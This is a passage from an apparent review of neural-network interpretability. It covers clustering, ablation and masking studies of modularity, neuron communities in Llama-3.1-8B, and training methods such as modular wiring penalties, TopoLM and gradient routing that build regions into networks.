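If we separate the odd units from the even ones, we cut four edges, each with a strength of 1. The odd units have a volume of 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 and the even units 6 + 11 + 5 = 22, so the n-cut is 4/18 + 4/22, or about 0.40. Separating unit 5 from the others would cut a total strength of only 3, but its n-cut is higher, at 3/3 + 3/37, or about 1.08. Dividing by volume penalizes cutting off a single weakly connected unit.

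The n-cut divided by *k* is also a probability. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its units with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is 0.40/2, or about 20%.

No known algorithm finds the lowest n-cut efficiently in every case, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called *spectral clustering*:

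1. Put the edge strengths in a table *A*, with a row and a column for each unit. Put each unit's total edge strength on the diagonal of a second table, *D*.
2. Calculate the matrix *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*) and its *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each unit here, that the matrix only rescales. Those with small eigenvalues tend to give strongly connected units similar numbers.
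3. Treat each unit's *k* numbers as the coordinates of a point, and divide the points into *k* clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every unit, so it can't separate them into groups. The second clearly separates units 1, 3 and 5, with values of 1.15, 1.00 and 0.65, from units 2, 4 and 6, with values of −0.85, −0.82 and −0.75.

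Renumbering the six units reorders the rows and columns of *A* but doesn't change any of the sums or the groups. Permutation symmetry therefore doesn't affect clustering, which is why clustering appeals to researchers who have no anatomy to guide them.

Rescaling a ReLU unit does change the n-cut, however. If we double unit 3's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, the n-cut falls from 0.40 to 0.37. Filan and colleagues point out this problem and fix the scale of each unit when they train networks to be clusterable. In an ordinary network, the n-cut partly depends on the scales that training happened to produce.

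### Comparing trained networks with shuffled ones

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 clusters. They then made 50 copies of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer, clustered each copy, and compared its n-cut with the original's. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, its clusters depend on how its weights are arranged, not just on its having a few large weights and many small ones.

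They began with simple networks of four hidden layers, each with 256 units, which classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Some networks trained with *dropout*, which silences a random half of the units at each training step. The team also *pruned* the networks, gradually removing 90% of the connections during further training. These are the average n-cuts for digits:

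| Training | Trained network | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |

In each row, all five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Pruning lowered the n-cut most, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies by about as much. Dropout widened the gap between the trained and shuffled networks.

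These clusters are real but far from separate. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 clusters means that about 70% of a typical cluster's edge weight connects it to other clusters, compared with about 86% in untrained networks, which have n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4. A brain region with such a large share of its connections leading outside it would be hard to recognise from its wiring.

Other networks gave mixed results. After pruning, small convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. VGG networks trained on the small photos of CIFAR-10 were usually more clusterable than their shuffled copies only if they had both dropout and pruning. An L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, made simple networks far less clusterable than their shuffled copies (10.1 compared with 2.7 for pruned digit classifiers).

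Filan and colleagues also tested six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. The gap was sometimes tiny, as with Inception-V3, which had an n-cut of 2.91 while its shuffled copies averaged 2.94. Its designers built it from parallel branches, which shuffling leaves intact, so most of its low n-cut probably comes from the design.

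Clusters seem to form because the network learns something. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels couldn't learn the labels and became no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, even with pruning. With only 3,000 such images, networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

It is less clear that clusters correspond to separate parts of a task. In one dataset, each image showed two digits side by side and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the two halves separately before combining them. Networks trained on it were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, by a wider margin than networks trained to name a single class shown in both halves. But when the team mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, expecting different parts of the network to handle each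 kind, the n-cuts fell between those for digits alone and lines alone.

The results also depend on the number of clusters. Those with 4, 7 and 10 clusters resembled those with 12, but with 2 clusters none of the networks beat its shuffled copies. Anatomists also divide brains more or less finely, but they can check a border against the tissue, whereas nothing outside the clustering method determines how many clusters to use.

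### Testing what the clusters do

A group of strongly connected units does not necessarily perform a distinct function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters of units do in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They clustered the units of image classifiers using either the networks' weights or the correlations between the units' activations. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

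In one test, a lesion, the team removed a group of units and measured how far the network's accuracy fell and whether it fell more for some classes than others. In the other test, they used feature visualization to create the image that most strongly excited the whole group. If one image can strongly excite all the units, they probably respond to related things.

In every kind of network the team lesioned, more clusters were unusually important than chance would predict. The effect of removing a typical cluster varied by network. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removing a typical weight-based cluster reduced accuracy about 1.5 times as much as removing a random group, but in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy only about half as much. Clustering therefore found some important groups along with many that mattered little.

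Units within a cluster also shared features more than units in random groups did. In the VGG-16, a single image excited weight-based clusters roughly 9% to 16% more strongly than random groups. The effect is small, but it is good evidence because the team formed these clusters using only the weights. The activation-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks showed a much larger effect, but it is less informative because units that tend to be active together should be easier to excite with one image.

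The clusters did not specialise in particular classes. Removing one usually harmed performance more evenly across classes than removing a random group did, so this method is unlikely to find a module for a single class, such as dogs. Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to screen for groups worth studying, and note that the tests don't identify what a group does.

Strong separation in the wiring may not be enough to produce specialisation either. Network scientists often measure *modularity* with a score, *Q*, which is the share of edge strength inside groups minus the share expected if edges connected units at random. With two groups of equal size, *Q* can be at most 0.5. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) studied networks made of two sub-networks, each with its own sub-task, and found that a *Q* of 0.35 was compatible with little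 or no specialisation. At that score, 85% of the connection strength is inside the sub-networks, far more than in the clusters of ordinary trained networks. Only extreme separation reliably led each sub-network to specialise.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

Clustering units by function requires a definition of similarity, which could be based on what the units respond to or on how they affect the output. In a digit classifier, for example, one unit might respond to a loop and another to a tail, yet both might make the answer "9" more likely.

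In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared the two approaches in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They measured "upstream" similarity by how much two units' activations varied together across images, or by whether changes to the same pixels affected both. They measured "downstream" similarity by how similarly the units affected the network's outputs, or by how much the effect of one unit on the error depended on the other. They computed each of these four measures with and without a correction for overall size, giving eight in total.

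For each measure, they searched each layer for the clusters that gave the highest *Q*, using the similarity between units as the edge strength. They did not fix the number of clusters in advance, and it rarely exceeded six. Clusters from different upstream measures were mostly similar, as were clusters from different downstream measures. But there was little agreement between upstream and downstream clusters, even though every comparison was within one layer of one network.

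Untrained networks already showed much of the agreement among downstream measures, so that much can't reflect what the networks had learned. The upstream measures agreed with one another only as a result of training, which also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream measures.

In brains, too, neurons that receive similar inputs may send their outputs to different places, but anatomists can mark a region before deciding which kind of similarity to study. Researchers who find modules by function have to choose the kind of similarity first, so two laboratories that choose differently will draw different maps of the same network.

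Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised *Q* far more than penalties on the weights did. They had predicted the opposite, expecting dropout to spread each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another. A network trained with dropout can't rely on any one unit, so it helps to have several that do the same thing. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Filan and colleagues found stronger clusters with dropout. If so, some of those clusters are groups of redundant units rather than modules in the engineering sense, where each module solves its own piece of the problem.

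### Networks that learn the same function twice

Clusters of units can also miss modules that share units but use different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for modules among individual weights. They train a network, freeze its weights, and choose one part of its task. Then they train a *mask*, which keeps some of the weights and sets the rest to zero:

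1. Every weight gets its own probability of staying in the network, at first 0.9.
2. At each step, the program keeps or removes each weight at random with that probability and measures performance on the chosen part of the task.
3. It adjusts the probabilities to improve performance, with a penalty for keeping weights that the task doesn't need.
4. At the end, it keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

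The weights that remain are the module for that part of the task. The procedure is fairly repeatable. When the team trained two masks for the same pair of classes in the same image classifier, an average of 93% of the weights that appeared in either mask appeared in both.

They used these masks to test whether networks use separate weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same module each time a function is needed. In a network trained to either add or multiply two numbers, the masks for the two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in the hidden layers, so there was some specialisation.

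To test reuse, they trained networks to calculate two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each. Only the last two digits of each sum counted, so answers ranged from 0 to 99. An efficient network would send both pairs of numbers through the same adder.

Instead of reusing the same weights for both sums, the networks learned addition separately for each pair of numbers. With only the weights needed for *a* + *b*, a simple feedforward network got every *a* + *b* right but only 1% of the *c* + *d* sums, no better than guessing. When the team removed only those weights, the network still got 94% of the *c* + *d* sums right. A recurrent network separated the weights for the two sums even more, although it could have used the same weights to do one sum after the other.

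Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle to reuse is moving data to the right place. To reuse an adder, the network has to deliver *c* and *d* to it in the same form as *a* and *b*. But the weights that carry the numbers also transform them, and training doesn't easily find weights that preserve the form. It is easier to build a second adder next to the second pair of inputs.

They saw similar duplication in networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They first trained a network on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on a set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed nearly half of the output weights for "jump", and performance on combinations such as "jump twice" fell sharply. The network had evidently learned separate weights for particular combinations, although the same rule covers all of them.

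A function may therefore not identify a single part that could serve as a landmark, even within one network. "The adder" would be ambiguous in these networks, just as "the hunger neurons" would be if each mouse had two unconnected populations of them. The experiments were small, though, and the result may not apply to large language models, which have to use the same arithmetic in far more settings.

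### Neuron communities in a language model

Masks require the researcher to choose a function in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues instead start from ten million ordinary prompts and look for groups of hidden neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly work together, which they call *communities* (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026).

The first step estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's prediction of the next word. If *h* is the neuron's activation and *p* is the probability of the most likely next token, the neuron's score is

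|*h* × ∂log *p* / ∂*h*|

which is the activation multiplied by how quickly the log probability changes with it. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2, where each extra unit of activation raises the log probability by 0.3, scores 0.6. The team keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt.

Next they build a graph that connects neurons that are often among the top five on the same prompts. Some neurons are in the top five so often that they coincide with almost every other neuron, so the strength of an edge depends on how far the number of shared prompts exceeds chance. Suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts. By chance, they would share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. The team's threshold for an edge is 8 standard deviations above chance, so 1,400 shared prompts (more than 12 above) would produce an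 edge, but 1,100 (about 3 above) would not.

An algorithm called Leiden then divides the graph into communities. It looks for the division that maximises the sum of

(edge strength − γ)

over all pairs of neurons in the same community. The number γ is the *resolution*. A high γ makes it costly to keep weakly connected neurons together, so the communities are smaller. The researchers ran the algorithm at six resolutions and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 neurons that were important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

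So far the communities are only candidates, because neurons can be active together without doing anything together. The team tested them on new prompts with three ablations, each within a chosen set of layers:

- **Necessity.** Removing the community must change the prediction substantially.
- **Sufficiency.** Removing all the other hidden neurons in those layers, except those that are nearly always important, must leave the prediction almost unchanged.
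- **Layer necessity.** Removing the community along with those other neurons must change the prediction substantially. Otherwise the layers didn't matter for that prompt, and passing the sufficiency test would mean nothing.

They measured the changes by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the sets become more different. They counted a change as substantial if the divergence was at least 0.7, and a prediction as almost unchanged if it was at most 0.2.

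### Six neurons for "an"

One community of neurons makes Llama follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. Llama's most likely next word after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but removing six of the community's neurons changes it to "crucial". These six neurons are each in a different layer, between layers 2 and 14.

Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The team then removed all 86,016 hidden neurons in those six layers except the six and four others that are nearly always important. The median divergence was only 0.053, so for this one choice the six neurons account for almost everything that the hidden neurons of those layers contribute.

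The six neurons can compensate for one another's removal. The team again removed all the other hidden neurons except the four, then tested every combination of the six on 100 prompts. Removing any one of the six made hardly any difference. Keeping only the layer 14 neuron of the six gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed, but the other five could fully replace it. Ablating neurons one at a time would therefore have made all six seem unimportant.

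One community, which copies names from earlier in the text, is less redundant. Removing one of its neurons raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Other communities select "is" or "are" after "there", close parentheses, or complete phrases such as "each other". The team used a language model to sort the communities found at one resolution by function, and 42% fell under common phrases. Only 3% fell under grammar, but these accounted for 15% of the prompts explained by any community, because grammatical choices come up often.

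The method can also find known neurons. Earlier researchers had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that perform addition, and found that the model reuses them for questions about hours, months and weekdays. The scores from Shilov and colleagues' first step ranked 17 of the 28 among the top 40 neurons in that layer on ordinary sums, and 14 of the 15 relevant ones on questions about weekdays. Since the model reuses its addition neurons, large language models may reuse functions in a way that the small networks of Csordás and colleagues did not.

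### How much of the model the communities cover

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share falls to 8.7% if a single community must account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for twelve layers. Even the successes are only partial explanations, because the other layers, the attention heads and everything the model computed at earlier words stay intact.

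Some of this coverage would appear even with the wrong communities. In a smaller run, the team swapped neurons between communities in the same layer, which kept each community's size and layers but mixed up its members. The scrambled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The real communities did clearly better, but passing the tests on a few prompts is only weak evidence for any one community.

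The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on computations spread across many neurons, or the method may have missed the right groups. For example, it uses only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find neurons that work together across several words. Shilov and colleagues also found that the communities depend on which texts they use to build the graph.

The borders also depend on the resolution. The best single resolution covered only 5.7% of prompts, and the six together reached 10.3% because each found communities that the others missed. A neuron belongs to at most one community at any one resolution, but it may belong to a small community at one and a larger community at another, so the pooled communities overlap. The clusters in a cell atlas similarly depend on the threshold for splitting them, but the atlas's classes, subclasses and clusters are nested, whereas pooled communities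 may not be. There may therefore be no single map of the model with each neuron in one place.

### Modules as landmarks

Within one checkpoint, a neuron community is a good target for experiments. A researcher can ablate the "an" neurons by their layer and number, and knows from the tests what the ablation should do. A cluster based on weights alone is much less useful for this, because she knows that its units are strongly connected but not what they are for. However, it is more independent evidence, because nobody looked at the network's behaviour to find it. Weight-based clusters would be a fair substitute for brain regions if they matched functions closely, but the results of Hod and colleagues are too weak for that.

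Finding the same module in a second network is much harder, and most of these studies didn't attempt it. Filan and colleagues trained several networks under each condition but compared only how clusterable they were, and two networks with the same n-cut can have entirely different modules. Csordás and colleagues showed that their masks were repeatable only within the same trained network, and Shilov and colleagues studied only one language model.

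The direct evidence gives little reason to expect modules to match exactly across networks. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) trained networks to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, using a method that rewards modularity. Different random seeds gave visibly different patterns of modules. Even random changes to the same starting weights, with a typical size of one millionth, led to a quite different arrangement between the second layer and the output, although most modules stayed in the same positions.

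Some general features did recur. The networks usually had an odd number of modules, which would suit a majority vote, and the same small pattern, with three units feeding one, appeared many times between the first two layers. Li and colleagues also found that some clusters of units in one image classifier closely resembled clusters in another trained from a different seed. A researcher can use a recurring pattern to decide what sort of module to look for, but if a network contains many copies of it, she still can't match each copy to its counterpart in another network.

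Independent component analysis (ICA), a method used in brain imaging, offers another way to look for groups that recur. It separates recorded activity into patterns that are as statistically independent as possible, and neuroscientists use it to find sets of areas that are active together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the neurons of language models. *FNF* (2026) compares such groups between models and reports that they are consistent within a family of models but differ enough between families that they can be used to identify a model's family. Models in a family often share a design and training data, and sometimes weights, so this consistency is encouraging only for close relatives. Because the groups differ between families, they are of little help in applying a finding from one family to another.

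The "an" community would make a good test case, because any competent model of English has to choose between "a" and "an". A researcher could run community discovery on a model trained from another seed and look for a group that passes the tests on prompts ending in "an". She would almost certainly find a group that performs the same function, though not necessarily a small one. To show that it was the same module, she would need to compare properties that the search hadn't used, such as the depths of the neurons, their output weights, or how well they replace one another. If the second group had forty neurons in the last few layers, the two models would follow the same rule of English grammar using different modules.

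## Building regions and modules into networks

Researchers who train a network can build modules in instead of searching for them afterwards. They can penalise long connections or connections between groups, push neighbouring units to respond alike, or choose which part of the network learns from which data. Most of these methods produce regions that are visible in a diagram. But a region works as a landmark only if it does the same job after retraining from another seed, and few studies of these methods test this.

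### Evolving networks with costly connections

Since Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, some neuroscientists have suspected that brains are modular partly because long connections use a lot of resources. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested this idea in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) by evolving small networks on a computer.

Each network received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain four-pixel patterns counted as objects, and the task was to detect whether both sides contained one. Each trial started with 1,000 random networks. Fitter networks left more copies, and random mutations changed the copies' connections. In half of the trials, fitness depended only on correct answers. In the others, wiring cost (the sum of the squared lengths of all connections) also affected selection, but only a quarter of the time, because performance presumably matters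 more to an animal.

These are the results for the best network from each trial after 25,000 generations, with 50 trials of each kind:

| | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score, *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

Clune and colleagues then took networks with perfect scores and changed the task to reporting whether either side contained an object. Those that had evolved with a penalty on wiring needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others.

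Performance alone doesn't favour modules, because networks can perform perfectly with or without them. Among the networks that perform perfectly, those with the lowest wiring penalty are modular, so penalising wiring pushes evolution towards modules. The effect persisted when the penalty depended only on the number of connections, and when researchers scrambled the positions of the input pixels.

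It also appeared, more weakly, when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which can't be divided into left and right. Separate modules in the wiring are therefore not good evidence that the task has separate parts.

### Giving units a position

*Seeing is Believing* applies the same idea to ordinary training, in a method called brain-inspired modular training. Every unit gets a position on a plane, with each layer forming a row. Training then minimises

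prediction error + λ × (sum of *d*|*w*| over all connections)

where *w* is a connection's weight, *d* is its length and λ sets how much wiring matters. A similar penalty applies to the units' constants. The length of a connection is the sideways distance between its two units plus the gap between the rows.

For example, units G and H are at positions 0 and 2 in one row, and units J and K are at the same positions in the next row. The rows are 0.5 apart.

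| Connection | Weight | Length | Length after swapping J and K |
|---|---|---|---|
| G–J | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| G–K | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| H–J | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The wiring cost is 0.5 + 7.5 + 5 = 13 before the swap and 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 5 after it, ignoring any other connections of J and K. The swap doesn't change the network's function because of permutation symmetry. After the swap, G–J is five times as long as the other two connections, so the penalty pushes its weight towards zero five times as hard, and the connection will survive only if the network's performance depends on it.

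Training by small steps can get stuck before it reaches such an arrangement, because it would have to weaken useful weights first. Every 200 steps, the program therefore picks the units with the largest total weights and swaps each one with the unit in its layer that gives the greatest reduction in wiring length, if any swap reduces it.

A network trained this way on two formulas with no variables in common split into two separate halves. Another learned to calculate

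√((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²)

and had only one active unit in its third hidden layer, which tracked the sum under the root. The cost in performance was modest for handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three sets of formulas the errors stayed small but rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 11.

The networks that add numbers on a clock show that visible modules can still be hard to interpret. One had three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. *Seeing is Believing* compares the modules to voters in a majority vote, but in a simple majority vote the remaining two should usually still get the answer right. These modules therefore seem to depend on one another more than voters do.

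Giving units positions also didn't make the layout repeatable, since different random seeds produced different patterns of modules. Distance doesn't even determine which side is left and which is right, because a network and its mirror image have practically the same wiring cost if the inputs and outputs can move too, as they could in most of these experiments.

Researchers can also use swapping alone to tidy up a trained network. *KAN 2.0* (2024) reports this for ordinary networks and for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a separate curve for each connection instead of using a fixed activation function in each unit. In one task, each of five outputs depended on its own pair of input bits, and swapping made the modules visible in both kinds of network.

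In the other task, the networks had to compute the majority within each of three groups of three bits, then the majority of those three results. The KAN's modules were visible even before swapping. In the ordinary network, the first layer's weights showed some grouping, but the overall structure was unclear both before and after swapping. Swapping only changes where units are drawn, so it can't separate groups that the trained weights mix together. The ordinary network may have solved the task without clearly separate modules, or the search over swaps may have missed a better arrangement.

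### Cutting the connections between clusters

A more direct approach is to choose the clusters before training and penalise the weights between them. Filan and colleagues tried an early version and found little loss of accuracy in simple networks. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide a layer's units into four equal blocks and minimise

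prediction error − λ*C*

where *C* is the share of the squared weights that lies inside the blocks. It would be about 0.25 for random weights and is 1 if the blocks are completely separate. Golechha and colleagues also tried choosing the blocks with a clustering algorithm, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they settled on arbitrary blocks.

The effect of modular training on accuracy depends on the task. A small transformer learned clock addition perfectly with all its components completely clustered, but a version of the language model Gemma did worse on chemistry problems after modular training than after ordinary training. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) tested the same kind of penalty on image classifiers. With the penalty, accuracy on 100 classes from ImageNet was 57.7%, compared with 58.8% for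 ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, another set of photos, it was 49.0% compared with 47.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Golechha and colleagues found that clustering made circuits smaller in a network trained on CIFAR-10. If units in different blocks hardly affect each other, a researcher tracing how the network recognises a truck can ignore most of the connections between blocks, even without knowing what each block is for.

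However, the blocks did not become more specialised. In the CIFAR-10 network, one block could recognise trucks without the others, and the network did badly on trucks without that block. But an ordinary network divided into blocks showed the same kind of specialisation. In the language models, the team found hardly any specialisation with either kind of training.

The blocks are also interchangeable, because swapping two of them along with their weights changes neither the network's output nor *C*. A truck block could therefore have any of the four numbers in another run.

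### Maps of similar units

Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex often respond to similar things. In the primary visual area, the line angle that neurons respond to most strongly rotates smoothly around certain points, forming patterns called pinwheels. In later areas, whole patches respond mainly to faces or to scenes. *Topographic* models imitate this with a loss that pushes nearby units to respond alike, which also indirectly keeps wiring short.

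In 2024, Margalit and colleagues applied such a loss to every layer of a vision network. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this network developed pinwheels in its early layers and category-selective regions in its later ones. It also reports that achieving spatial order has reduced task performance in some topographic vision models.

Rathi and colleagues extended the method to a language model about the size of GPT-2 small. Each attention layer and MLP block in TopoLM adds 784 numbers to a token's vector in the residual stream, and each of these outputs has a place on a 28 × 28 grid. The spatial loss for a layer is

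½(1 − corr(*r*, *d*))

Here *r* lists the correlation between each pair of outputs, *d* lists one divided by the distance between them, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. To save computation, the program calculates this for only a few small neighbourhoods at a time.

Suppose three outputs are in a row, with pairwise distances of 1, 1 and 2, so *d* is (1, 1, 0.5). If *r* is (0.7, 0.7, 0.2), the two lists are perfectly correlated and the loss is 0. If *r* is (0.2, 0.2, 0.7), so that the two ends are most alike, the loss is 1.

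The team shuffled the grid positions separately for each layer. Without the shuffling, the model kept the spatial loss low by passing the same pattern from one layer to the next.

TopoLM developed some clusters that respond more to verbs than to nouns, and others that respond more to nouns. Rathi and colleagues measured this clustering with Moran's *I*, which is near 0 for an unordered map and approaches 1 when neighbours are very similar. It was 0.48 in TopoLM, 0.11 in an otherwise identical model trained without the spatial loss, and 0.96 in human brain scans. The clusters were much clearer for concrete words (0.80) than for abstract ones (0.23). This difference is in line with an earlier brain-imaging study, although TopoLM had learned only from text.

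A brain scanner averages the activity of many neighbouring neurons, so the team also blurred the models' activations before comparing them with scans. This raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the ordinary model's from 0.11 to 0.60. Blurring can therefore make a nearly unordered network look fairly well organised, so the unblurred scores are better evidence that training produced a map.

The map made the model worse at predicting text and judging grammar. TopoLM gave the correct next token about 10% less probability, on a geometric average, than the ordinary model did, and it scored 0.71 compared with 0.76 on BLiMP, a test of grammar. But after further training on the language-understanding tasks in GLUE, TopoLM did better, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.65, perhaps because the spatial loss reduced overfitting.

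A smooth map can also lack the expected regions. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model that develops maps because its attention layers have only local connections, with no significant loss in performance. When Rathi and colleagues tested the model with the same verbs and nouns, its Moran's *I* was 0.66, higher than TopoLM's, but few of its units reliably distinguished verbs from nouns. The comparison with TopoLM is rough because Topoformer learned from a much smaller set of texts.

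Rathi and colleagues compared one TopoLM with one ordinary model, so their results can't show whether a verb region would form in the same place if the model were trained again. The spatial loss gives little reason to expect that it would. Rotating or reflecting a square grid leaves every distance unchanged, so the same map could appear in any of eight orientations. Embryos avoid this ambiguity because signalling molecules mark which end is which. TopoLM also has a separate map for each layer, whereas the cortex is one continuous sheet.

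### Experts as regions

Many large language models have boundaries built into their design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, several smaller networks, called experts, take the place of an MLP block. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If *x* is the token's vector, the output is

*g*₁(*x*)*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂(*x*)*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ(*x*)*E*ₙ(*x*)

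where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the router's weight for it, which is zero if the router didn't choose that expert.

Every hidden unit belongs to one expert, so the boundaries between experts are exact. But as with attention heads, the order of experts is arbitrary. Swapping experts 3 and 7, along with their router weights, doesn't change the output, so an expert's number doesn't identify the corresponding expert in another training run.

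An expert may not even have a distinct function. Rossigneux and Haroun point out that separate modules can represent the same information. To encourage specialisation, they divide one layer of an image classifier into blocks and, for each image, switch off all but the most active one. An added loss, which doesn't use the images' labels, favours one clearly most active block for each image but roughly equal use of the blocks overall.

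With four blocks, accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes was 57.8%, about one percentage point lower than with ordinary training. The choice of block carried 0.65 nats of information about the image's class, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance.

The ablations are less impressive. Removing a block reduced accuracy by 22 percentage points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11 points on the others, a gap of 11 points. In an ordinary network divided into blocks, the reductions were 32 and 22 points, a gap of 10. The two networks differed clearly only when the researchers removed blocks in the next layer, where the gap was 18 points, compared with 7 in the ordinary network.

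Rossigneux and Haroun also compared a four-block network with a separately trained eight-block network. About 28% of the class pairs that shared a block in the four-block network also shared one in the eight-block network, compared with 14% by chance. If the eight-block network had split every block of 25 classes in two, about 48% of the pairs would have stayed together. The groupings therefore recur to some extent, but a researcher would still have to work out which block is which in each network.

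### Choosing what a region learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, settle this in advance by deciding which data can change which part of the network. In ordinary training, the program runs an example through the network, measures the error, and works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. Gradient routing leaves the forward run alone but blocks or weakens the backward calculation in chosen places. If a unit's activation is *a*, the program replaces it with

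*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × stop(*a*)

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a*, but the backward calculation treats it as a constant. The two parts always add up to *a*, so the prediction doesn't change. If *m* is 1, the unit's incoming weights learn from the example as usual. If *m* is 0, they learn nothing from it. The researcher sets *m* separately for each unit and kind of data.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. Training on digits 0 to 4 could update only the top half of this code, and training on digits 5 to 9 only the bottom half. A penalty on large values discouraged each half from carrying unnecessary information.

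To check the result, the team trained a second decoder on the bottom half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The test is demanding because a code learned from only five digits normally contains enough information to reconstruct the other five. The results hardly varied across 20 runs, which is strong evidence that a region can keep its function when researchers retrain a network.

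The method can also assign a chosen concept to a single coordinate of the residual stream. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the team let the model learn to predict "California" only through the first coordinate in layers 6 to 18. When they later added a number to that coordinate, the model wrote about California. The coordinate also became associated with related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the team had routed only "California".

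Once a region has learned something useful from the data routed to it, it also helps with related data, which leaves less for other regions to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. It matters because developers rarely manage to label every relevant example.

Even when a function's location is known, removing that region can affect other functions. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team routed 20 words related to virology to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these units raised the model's loss by 1.69 on virology texts, but also by 1.94 on ordinary educational ones, so the units had learned more than virology. After brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology examples, the loss remained 0.18 higher on virology texts but only 0.03 higher on ordinary ones.

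Gradient routing can also give experts known roles. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to one of two kinds of square, a diamond or a ghost. When they had a label for the square it reached, they updated only the expert for that kind. The agent could then head for diamonds using only the diamond expert. With labels for 5% of squares, it performed about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

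A routed region is closer to a genetic label than anything the other methods produce, because its location and intended function are known before anyone studies the finished network. But developers must choose the functions and label some of the data before training, so the method can't mark a function that nobody anticipated. The results also depend heavily on which data developers route and how large a region they choose. In one experiment, performance on other data fell as the amount of routed data grew.

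### Scale

Mixture of experts is the only one of these designs known to have reached frontier scale. Rossigneux and Haroun describe it as a reliable way to build models with up to trillions of parameters. It appeals to developers because it makes a model larger without increasing the computation for each token. The boundaries between experts are a by-product.

The other methods remain at the research stage. The networks in *Seeing is Believing* took at most two hours to train on a laptop processor. Golechha and colleagues went as far as fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, about a thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model.

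Gradient routing is probably the easiest to scale up, because the masks need only a few lines of code and little extra computation. Choosing which data to route is harder. In their language models, Cloud and colleagues routed individual words regardless of context, and they expect some capabilities will require decisions about whole passages.

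## Dictionary learning as a substitute for a cell atlas

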